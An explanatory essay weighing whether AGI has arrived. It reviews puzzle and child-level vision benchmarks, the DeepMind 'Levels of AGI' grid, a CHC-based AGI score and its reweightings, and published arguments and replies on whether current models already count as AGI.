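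With pictures, the models did very poorly, and they often got even the size of the grid wrong. Letting o3 reason for longer did not help, but giving it Python did, probably because it could then run ordinary image-processing software. The scores of 6% for o3 and 25% for GPT-4V do not show that o3 was worse at reading images, because GPT-4V was given only the simplest puzzles and could answer in words, while o3 had to turn the picture into an exact grid of numbers.

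Beger and colleagues then asked each model to state the rule it had used, a step most tests of this kind leave out. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups: rules the puzzle's designers intended, different rules that also fitted the examples, and rules that did not fit. The models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models got their answers.

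o3 gave the intended rule for the puzzle about the middle square. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits both examples in the simplified version above. In example 1 each colour occurs once, and the second smallest of the codes 1, 2 and 3 is 2, which is red. In example 2 the rarest colour is yellow, so the rule picks yellow. On the test grid, however, the rule gives red when the answer is blue. On the real puzzle, Claude's rule happened to produce the right grid.

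About 27% of o3's correct answers to text puzzles came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules that people gave for their correct answers. People also saw colours where the models were given numbers. People given numbers might take the same shortcuts as the models, but nobody has tested this.

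The pattern was reversed with images, where o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. The models had often found the rule but failed to apply it, so their scores understated their ability at abstraction.

Mitchell and Moskvichev do seem to have raised the bar as models improved, but the charge that they moved the goalposts is weak. In 2023 they took high accuracy across many variations of a concept to indicate a robust grasp of it. Once o3 had matched people's accuracy on text, they argued that accuracy was not enough. A critic could fairly add that in 2023 they had counted a right answer from GPT-4V as a success even when it stated the wrong rule. But they had offered accuracy as an indicator of understanding particular concepts, never as sufficient for general intelligence, and they had specific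 evidence that it was misleading. The new measure also improved the models' standing on images, so someone who only wanted to deny machines credit would not have chosen it.

### Tests a child can pass

The gap between text and images was easy to miss because models did so well on image tests that looked harder. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on the best known of these, MMMU, a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects. It also cites earlier work in which a model scored 42.9% without receiving the images. A good part of the test evidently measures what a model knows or can guess from the wording of the question, so a high score is weak evidence that the model sees well.

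Chen and colleagues wanted questions that knowledge would not help answer. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, removed pictures with much text, and ended up with 388 questions, which they called BabyVision. In a typical question, tangled lines join three pieces of rubbish to three bins, and the task is to match each piece to its bin. Others involve counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, or finding the piece that fits a gap.

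Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on BabyVision. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults made no mistakes at counting blocks, but no model scored above 20.5%. The researchers also gave a 20-question version to 80 children from one school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

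*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from January 2026, reports similar results on 500 multiple-choice questions of ten kinds, including reading clocks, fitting jigsaw pieces and following a path through a maze. GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.5. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. With so few children, that score is better treated as a check that the questions suit children than as a measure of what children can do. Larger models were not reliably better. In one family of open models, the version with 8 billion weights slightly outscored the one with 30 billion.

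Following lines was the models' weakest ability in *KidVis* and one of the weakest in BabyVision. In the rubbish puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro described its route confidently but switched to another line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. Chen's team think this happens because a model turns the picture into something like a verbal description, which doesn't keep track of individual curves. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the step that cuts an image into small squares, since it also cuts every line into pieces. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its explanation.

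Models also made mistakes by relying too much on what is typical. When Wang's team showed them a cat with five legs, they often answered that it had four. That answer is correct for nearly every photograph of a cat, which helps explain how models could do well on ordinary image questions without picking up much detail from the image.

### Scores from late 2026

These January scores were soon out of date. NVIDIA's documentation for Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists a BabyVision score of 85.7. That is within nine points of the adults' score, while the best model in January was 44 points behind. But Kimi K3 could use Python, so some of the improvement may come from the harness, the software around the model. Moonshot also reported the score itself, and several of its employees helped create BabyVision. None of this makes the score wrong, but an independent run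 without Python would better measure what the model itself can see.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* is a newer test of how models handle space. A model looks at about 20 photographs of the inside of a flat and draws its floor plan, for 50 flats in a row. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score, but this is far from perfect, so matching people here doesn't mean doing the task well. Kimi K3 ranks behind 19 other models on this test, so its BabyVision result may not be the best that late-2026 models can manage.

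Scientific images remain harder. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) contains 161 tasks in which a model interprets a scientific image and answers questions about the evidence in it, using code and image-inspection tools. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, having answered 103 of the tasks correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 101. Using tools more often did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly the same, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Because these tasks require scientific understanding as well as sight, a failure on one of them is much harder to interpret than a failure to follow a line.

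### Solving a puzzle every time

Problems with vision cannot explain every recent failure. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new ConceptARC puzzles, and checked them all by hand. They gave the puzzles to the models as text. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids, so the researchers could see whether a model that solved one grid would also solve the others.

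The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It was good at puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and much worse at counting puzzles (33%) and puzzles about whether things are the same or different (36%).

How bad is 23%? If Qwen had either known the rule perfectly or not at all, it would have got all ten grids right in 63% of the puzzles. If each grid had been an independent gamble with a 63% chance of success, the figure would be

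$$0.63^{10} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. The real figure lies between the two, so Qwen often had part of the rule, or had the rule and made slips in applying it. Slips matter a lot on such a strict measure. A solver who knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would complete only 35% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues compare models with other models, which leaves open how often a person would get all ten.

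The puzzles do not seem to be at fault, since for 69% of them, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. The same models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been online since 2023, and 31% on the new set. Some of the old puzzles may have been in the models' training data, although the new ones may simply be harder.

A small network built for grid puzzles again did better than the general models. It has about 18 million weights, compared with Qwen's 27 billion. After training on 24 examples of each puzzle, it got all ten grids right in 58% of the puzzles, as one would expect from Chollet's argument about skill and training data. When it trained on only three examples per puzzle, the number the general models received, it completed 2%.

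Mondorf's team tested only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. They therefore didn't test leading closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable, which may not be equally inconsistent.

### Does weak vision count against generality?

A blind person would fail nearly every question in BabyVision, and nobody would doubt their general intelligence for that reason. So general intelligence cannot require sight. A defender of GPT-4V could argue that it was a general reasoner with poor vision, and that its 25% score on the grid puzzles should count only against its vision.

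The defence that models failed because of poor vision rather than poor reasoning works better for o3 than for GPT-4V. On text, o3 matched people's accuracy, and on images it often found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Beger's team also cite studies of other picture puzzles in which models struggled mostly because of vision. Poor vision can't explain why GPT-4 solved only a third of the ConceptARC puzzles as text. That score counts against its reasoning, which a general intelligence would need for almost everything.

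The comparison with blindness is also limited, because blind people learn how objects fit together by touching them and moving around them, and can reason well about space. Chen's team believe that models fail to count hidden blocks because they cannot represent a three-dimensional structure. If so, models would also struggle with spatial tasks that don't involve pictures, such as planning how to load a van, and this would be a more serious weakness than bad vision. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same stack of blocks as a list of coordinates, much as the coloured grids were given as numbers.

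How much the weakness matters also depends on the definition of AGI. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that couldn't see at all would lose only ten points out of 100, but any serious weakness in vision would still rule a model out as an AGI, because they require full marks. Under OpenAI's economic definition, weak vision matters because a great deal of paid work depends on seeing, from reading technical drawings to checking goods for damage. This one weakness can keep a model from doing thousands of tasks it could otherwise do.

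Being able to follow a tangled line is not enough to make a model AGI, and the researchers who built these tests did not claim it was. Sceptics who cited such failures in 2023 or in January 2026 had evidence of a particular weakness. As models overcome that weakness, those sceptics should stop citing it, but they need not agree that AGI has arrived.

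## Two scales that grade AGI by degree

Anyone who calls GPT-4V a rudimentary AGI assumes that AGI comes in degrees. If AGI is a single threshold, a model has either crossed it or not, and the term "rudimentary AGI" makes no sense. Two well-known scales are meant to define these degrees precisely. The chatbots of 2023 already have a low grade of AGI on one scale, while GPT-4 gets only about a quarter of the marks it would need to count as AGI on the other.

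### How "Levels of AGI" works

Researchers at Google DeepMind first published "Levels of AGI" in November 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4V widely. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, go through nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI and derive six principles for a better one:

1. It should concern what a system can do, whatever goes on inside. An AGI need not be conscious or think like a person.
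2. It should measure both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but an AGI can do without them.
4. A system should qualify once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work.
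5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The model for these stages was the standard set of levels for self-driving cars, which allows people to discuss partly automated cars clearly. The result is a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns:

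| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | not yet achieved |
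| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | not yet achieved |

A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half the comparison group. From level 2 up, that group includes only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares a model with people who are fluent and literate in English. The two columns allow the scale to give Deep Blue the second-highest grade for performance while still classing it as narrow.

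A system's overall grade is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues graded the leading chatbots "Emerging AGI". They judged them Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

The scale also lets people compare different definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues assigned level 1 to the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They assigned level 2 to the older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which their co-author Shane Legg had helped to popularise, and level 4 to the labour-replacing AGI described in OpenAI's charter. A later revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not change the grades of the 2023 models.

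### Where GPT-4V goes on the grid

Morris and colleagues did not grade GPT-4V, but the grid can be applied to it in steps.

The general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the 2023 demonstrations leave little doubt that GPT-4V had that range. Its metacognition is more doubtful. It could learn from examples in a prompt but did not retain what it learned for the next session, and it sometimes invented text that it could not read instead of indicating the problem. But the researchers put ChatGPT in the general column despite the same faults, so to be consistent, GPT-4V should go there too.

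According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued in 2025 that two columns are too few and proposed five levels of generality. The highest level is for a system that can do every kind of human cognitive task. GPT-4V would presumably fall somewhere in the middle of such a scale.

GPT-4V clearly fell short of the Competent row, which requires matching the median skilled adult at most tasks, because it was poor at planning, counting and reading dials. Whether it reached Emerging is harder to decide. It could match an unskilled person at a great many text tasks, and it read English text in pictures perfectly, but it failed most of the simplest coloured-grid puzzles, which almost anyone can solve.

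The grade therefore depends on which tasks are in the test and how many a system must pass, and both choices require judgement. Morris and colleagues deliberately offered no test battery and described their own placements as approximate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that GPT-4V matches an unskilled person on 80% of text tasks and 40% of image tasks. It would then pass 70% of the test if a quarter of the tasks involved images, but 50% if three-quarters did.

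The paper supports more than one answer to whether 70% is enough. A grade is supposed to reflect "most tasks", and passing the majority of a benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. But the researchers also expect the eventual pass mark to be "a very high percentage", and they say anyone can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. If that last rule were applied strictly, GPT-4V would lose its grade because of the grid puzzles alone. No other grade would fit, because the paper's grid has no row for an AI that is general but worse than an unskilled human.

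Emerging AGI is the most reasonable grade for GPT-4V because the model kept nearly all of GPT-4's ability with text and gained some ability with images. This reasoning relies on ChatGPT's grade, though, which experts estimated without a test.

### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure AGI with a number. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed using factor analysis. In this method, researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at mentally rotating shapes are usually good at mentally folding paper too, both probably depend on a shared ability.

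The theory has three layers, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also a co-author of the AGI definition, listed 16 broad abilities in 2009. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical and sensory ones, such as smell, touch and movement, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth ten points each:

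| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| **Long-term memory storage** | **0** | **0** |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| **Visual processing** | **0** | **4** |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

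The domain scores add up to the published totals. Each domain consists of smaller tasks that anyone can set and mark by hand, and different graders may reach different scores.

Neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage, which covers tasks like recalling yesterday's shopping list or the topic of an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a kind of amnesia that developers partly hide with workarounds. One is to put an entire project into the prompt, so that working memory replaces long-term memory. Another is to let the model search for facts it cannot reliably recall. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality.

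GPT-4 scored zero for vision because the version tested could not process images. Vision is worth ten points: four for perception, three for generating images, two for visual reasoning and one for scanning a complex scene. GPT-5 scored two for perception and two for generation. GPT-4V could not generate images, so it would gain two points over GPT-4 if it matched GPT-5 on perception. Working memory includes further points for remembering images and linking them to other material, and GPT-5 scored two of those. Even if GPT-4V matched that too, its total would be only 31%.

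The zero for reasoning is harder to accept. GPT-4 solved a third of the ConceptARC puzzles, which require the kind of induction this domain is meant to test, and it tracked what John and Mark each believed about the cat. The published scores are all in whole points, so some of the zeros may reflect a weak ability rather than a missing one, and the total could be off by a few points.

### What happens when the weights change

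Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The general formula is

$$\text{Total} = \sum_{i} w_i s_i$$

where s is the percentage of marks a model earned in a domain, w is the domain's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Here are the totals with some other weights:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
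| All ten domains equal | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, literacy and mathematics share half the weight | 36% | 68% |
| Vision and hearing left out | 34% | 59% |
| Vision and long-term memory storage share half the weight | 17% | 43% |

GPT-4's total under the second set of weights is more than twice its total under the last. Each set could be defended. Someone who mainly wants help with office work might choose the second, someone impressed by what blind and deaf people can do might choose the third, and someone who wants a model to control a robot might choose the last.

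Even the list of domains affects the score. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two. If they had kept it as one and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

Some conclusions don't depend on the exact weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. Neither model can reach 100% if long-term memory storage has any weight.

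### What an average hides

A model can raise its average by getting better at what it already does well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system look general while completely lacking an essential ability. The proposed remedy is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

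When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls the result down. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, but it gets 30 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 at any p.

Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% (its total in the first release of the definition) to 24%.

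The criticism is sound, but the new numbers are sensitive to an arbitrary choice. A model that scores zero in any domain has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5, which has one zero among the ten domains, a geometric mean of 16%. A substitute 1,000 times larger would multiply that by the tenth root of 1,000, which is about 2, so GPT-5 would get about 32%. The combined score of 24% also depends partly on the substitute.

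Fourati also points out that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% score on a hard reasoning benchmark. But the two percentages measure different things, so there is no reason they should agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the main objection. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total. Their definition of AGI is a better defence, because it requires a total of 100%, which a system can reach only by scoring 100% in every domain. Strengths can therefore make up for a missing ability only in totals below 100%, which is a good reason not to read 57% as "more than halfway to AGI".

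### Do tests for people suit machines?

Two years before the AGI definition came out, Morris and colleagues warned that researchers should check whether psychological tests work on computers before using them as benchmarks. Emily Bender had raised a similar doubt about exams, and that doubt is stronger here because psychologists found these ten or so abilities by studying which skills go together in people. Almost nobody scores full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, as GPT-5 does, so the human categories may be the wrong way to divide up a model's abilities.

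Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a definition has to start with humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. This justifies using human abilities as a checklist, since a machine's abilities don't need to cluster as a human's do for us to test whether it can do what an educated adult can. The argument is a weaker defence of the total score, because nothing in the theory shows that speed should count as much as reasoning in a machine.

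Aguilera Briones usefully distinguishes the theory from the choice of tests, weights and pass mark. Psychologists developed the theory without intending to judge AI, so it isn't open to the suspicion that someone designed it to make a particular model look good or bad. The tests, weights and pass mark are open to that suspicion because they were chosen for AI after the models existed.

Many plainly intelligent people, not only blind people, would fall short of the 100% pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes someone who has mastered every tested ability, a higher standard than having a college degree. A score of 100% therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, though it might be sufficient.

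### A low grade of AGI or a quarter of the way

The label "Emerging AGI" suggests that GPT-4 was already a rudimentary but working AGI, while a score of 27% suggests that it was an incomplete version of something that would not count as AGI until more of it was in place.

The two scales differ partly because they compare the model with different people, and an unskilled human is much easier to match than a well-educated adult. Morris and colleagues also require a system to do only most tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues require all of them. A model that can't store any long-term memories can therefore keep the same grade on the first scale but can't qualify as AGI on the second.

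The footbridge is a fair comparison for the many short tasks GPT-4 could finish on its own, but the unfinished motorway is a better one for a job that takes weeks and requires remembering what happened on the first day.

However, the scales disagree less than their labels do. Morris and colleagues present their grid as a way to classify systems "on the path to AGI", and write that level 2, which no public system had reached, best fits many earlier ideas of AGI. An "emerging AGI" may therefore not yet be an AGI. Both teams held that the models of 2023 fell short of what most people had meant by the term. Anyone who cites the DeepMind paper as proof that GPT-4V was AGI leaves out the paper's explanation of the label.

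The DeepMind researchers did not move the goalposts. They kept the older standard, associated with Legg, at level 2 and reported that no system had met it. They added a lower grade without declaring that it was enough. It is natural to suspect them of lowering the standard, since ChatGPT was already available when they wrote their criterion and their employer had its own chatbot in the same cell of the grid. A different name for level 1 would have prevented a lot of confusion.

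The other definition is useful in this dispute for a different reason. Its 33 authors, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, agreed in October 2025 that a score of 100% "signifies AGI", so they are on record as accepting that score as sufficient. If a model scores 100% and one of them then demands something more, that person will be moving the goalposts.

That test may be slow to arrive because someone has to score the new models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% doesn't tell us what the models of late 2026 can do. Nor can we work that out by extending the trend, because although the total rose by 30 points between the two models, three domains, including long-term memory storage, did not improve at all.

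### DeepMind's later work on measuring progress

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg tried to supply the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but uses a different list, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition. It treats speed as something to measure across all tasks instead of a separate ability. The team thinks earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, missed parts of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

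In their procedure, evaluators first test a system on private tasks that it cannot have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each of the ten areas. The result is a profile with no overall total, which avoids having to choose weights and the problem of averages.

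The comparison group has changed since 2023. Most adults can't program, so a model could beat the median adult at programming and still be far below the median programmer. For specialist skills, the new standard is therefore much easier to meet than level 2 of the old one. But a profile shows any weakness in the ten areas, while the old grade required a system to do well at most tasks, not all.

The two scales also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. They admit this is awkward, since a model would count as more intelligent whenever someone improved the software around it, even if the model itself had not changed. A chatbot that saves notes and looks them up later might do well at memory under this rule, while Hendrycks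 and colleagues would probably regard the notes as a contortion.

Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They illustrate it with three imaginary systems and score no real ones, because good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still lacking. They also do not name a profile that would count as AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten areas would need "further scrutiny". This caution is scientifically sensible, but it means nobody can hold them to a fixed threshold. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public DeepMind competition to build the missing tests.

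A narrower test, Humanity's First Exam, followed on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, according to Kelly's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026), and measures how reliably language models answer easy everyday questions. A model has to get them right every time, not just once, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026). This takes up a point from the 2023 paper, in which Morris and colleagues argued that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough for its generality to count as AGI.

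DeepMind itself still talks about AGI as a single point in the future. In September 2026 it said that AGI is close, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). This doesn't contradict the 2023 "Emerging AGI" rating if the company now means level 2 or higher. But to check the prediction, we would need to know which level it means and which tasks would show that a system had reached it.

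## The published arguments that AGI has already arrived, and the replies

Some people think no further grading is necessary, because AGI is already here. An early example is *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, which Zoellner posted on the forum LessWrong before GPT-4 came out. Zoellner's evidence came from many separate systems. AI had scored in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and slightly below average on an IQ test, and other programs could draw, compose music and play the board game Diplomacy. Zoellner proposed as a rule of thumb that a large AI company can reach average human performance on a task with existing techniques if it spends enough, but admitted that nobody could refute this rule. One reader replied that a method which needs months of work by leading engineers for each new task is very different from one that solves general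 problems by itself.

Andy Matuschak's phrase "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" is another early statement of the view. He concedes three serious faults but still uses the term AGI. Writers who argue the case at greater length try to show why faults like these do not matter.

### The argument from generality

The fullest case from 2023 appeared that October in the magazine Noema, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4V. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, wrote about the leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Peter Norvig is a Stanford computer scientist who used to be Google's director of research. Their argument has four premises:

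1. Narrow systems do tasks that engineers chose in advance and trained them for. General systems can do tasks that their designers never envisioned.
2. The leading chatbots are general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of data they take in, the languages they use and the instructions they can follow.
3. The ability to follow new instructions, through in-context learning, separates them from all earlier AI, because it lets them attempt anything a user can describe.
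4. Their faults do not cancel their generality. ENIAC, a computer from 1945, was slow and unreliable, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

They concluded that the chatbots already had the most important parts of AGI, and that decades later people would recognise them as the first true examples of AGI.

A made-up word shows what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant by in-context learning. A user can tell a model that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, then ask for examples. Presumably no engineer trained the model for this task, but it can try, and "give" and "take" would be a correct answer. GPT-4V is relevant to the second premise because it added pictures to the kinds of data a chatbot could use. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that such models could in principle handle any kind of sensory data, which describes a possibility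 more than an achievement.

Marcus and Davis (2023) attacked the second premise in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had written that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as the task can be put into words and the result measured. Marcus and Davis replied that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, obey the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing facts. Marcus's nine-year-old was better at the multiplication. Some of their other examples, such as cross-examining a hostile witness, are hard to measure and so arguably fall outside the claim, but multiplication clearly falls within it.

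This reply depends on how well models perform, so it can stop holding as they improve. A model that can write and run Python, as o3 could in some of the grid-puzzle tests, can multiply numbers of any length. Critics who then bring up a different failure are not moving the goalposts, because Marcus and Davis offered multiplication only as a counterexample to a very broad claim.

Marcus and Davis disputed the third premise by arguing that technologies often turn out to have uses nobody planned. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, and researchers later trained neural networks on them. The web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop. Neither is an AGI, so having many uses is not enough. But the chatbots were new in that they could take on a new task from a description alone, whereas someone has to write a program before a graphics chip can do anything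 new.

The third premise is weaker on how well the models learned in this way. GPT-4V needed two solved examples to read a speedometer. Outsiders also could not easily show that a task was new to a model, because they did not know what GPT-4 had trained on. Openness about the training data would answer this objection in a way that better performance does not.

The comparison with ENIAC has to excuse all the other faults, but it helps less than it seems to. Computer scientists define a general-purpose computer exactly, as a machine that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so even a very slow machine can fully qualify. Intelligence has no comparable standard. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the 2026 post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, doubted that Alan Turing, who worked out the idea for computation, would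 have applied it to intelligence. Without such a standard, it is hard to separate a chatbot's faults from its generality. ENIAC could finish a calculation slowly, but a chatbot that invents facts has failed to write a biography, and each such failure narrows the range of tasks that is meant to make it general.

Marcus and Davis also asked how anyone could know that the models had the "most important" parts of AGI before somebody had built a complete one. They suspected that planning and a stable picture of the world were still missing. Ben Goertzel had reached a similar view a month earlier in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), which traced many of the models' practical weaknesses to their basic design and argued that gradual improvement was not a viable approach. Later models could prove Goertzel's prediction wrong, but Marcus and Davis's logical point about unknown parts would hold until people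 agreed that a complete AGI existed.

### Four explanations for the reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought most commentators avoided the label "AGI" for four reasons: healthy scepticism about tests, commitment to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic effects.

Like Bender, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubted that exams written for people were good tests of a model, in their case because developers may have tuned it to the exact kinds of question. People also tend to assume that a fluent answer comes from an intelligent source. The two writers therefore did not want anyone to call the chatbots AGI merely because they wrote well or had passed the bar exam.

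They made a subtler point about sudden jumps in ability. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a test gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model improves from 50% to 90% accuracy on each digit, and its errors are independent, its score changes from

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

The score seems to leap, although the underlying skill grew steadily. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded that general intelligence is continuous. This is awkward for their first premise, which relies on a real break between narrow and general systems. They could reply that the break is in what a system can attempt, and that how well it performs improves steadily. But a system just past the break could then be general yet bad at nearly everything, and many critics would not call that AGI.

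Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answered rival theories by distinguishing two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic doubts that a method will work, and must concede if a system built with it passes a good test. A prescriptive critic demands that an AGI also work in a particular way, however well it performs. They rejected this second demand because they thought a good test should be sufficient, and that people should amend any test that was not. In the dispute over goalposts, a sceptic who replaces a bad test after a machine passes it is therefore following the advice of two leading proponents of the claim that AGI has arrived.

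In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here," Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig counted Gary Marcus among the critics with rival theories, since he believes that AGI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. They answered that a neural network can in principle approximate any function a computer can compute. That is true, but it only means that suitable weights exist, not that training on text will find them.

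The last two explanations are about motives, but a person with a bad motive for doubting something may still be right. Motives can also affect people who claim AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas was a vice-president at Google, and Google's Bard was one of the chatbots that he and Norvig called AGI. Marcus and Davis understandably found this part of the essay condescending, since they had given reasons for doubt that had nothing to do with human uniqueness or jobs.

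### People as the reference case

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a more careful argument in the journal Nature. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

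1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence therefore cannot require anything that individual humans lack.
3. It does require enough breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within them. Clear human cases show how much is enough.
4. Current language models have as much breadth and depth as we expect of people.
5. We infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, and we should judge machines in the same way.

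As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, the four researchers used the human case to rule out four common requirements: that a general intelligence be perfect, master every subject, work like a human mind or surpass humans. The second step rules out three of these, because no individual is perfect, masters every subject or surpasses all humans. But every human has a mind that works like a human's, so to reject that requirement Chen and his colleagues need the separate claim that the brain is only one possible design for an intelligence. Their most persistent critics question whether we can ignore the design.

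Easwaran focused on the first step, noting that the four researchers had briefly set aside the view that not even humans have general intelligence. *Turing cycles*, another philosophical reply, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the Nature title may be yes in one sense and no in another. It also warns that the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" makes readers think of the robots in *Star Wars*. These replies do not depend on what models can do. They suggest that the conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, and the four researchers could accept that without giving up their argument.

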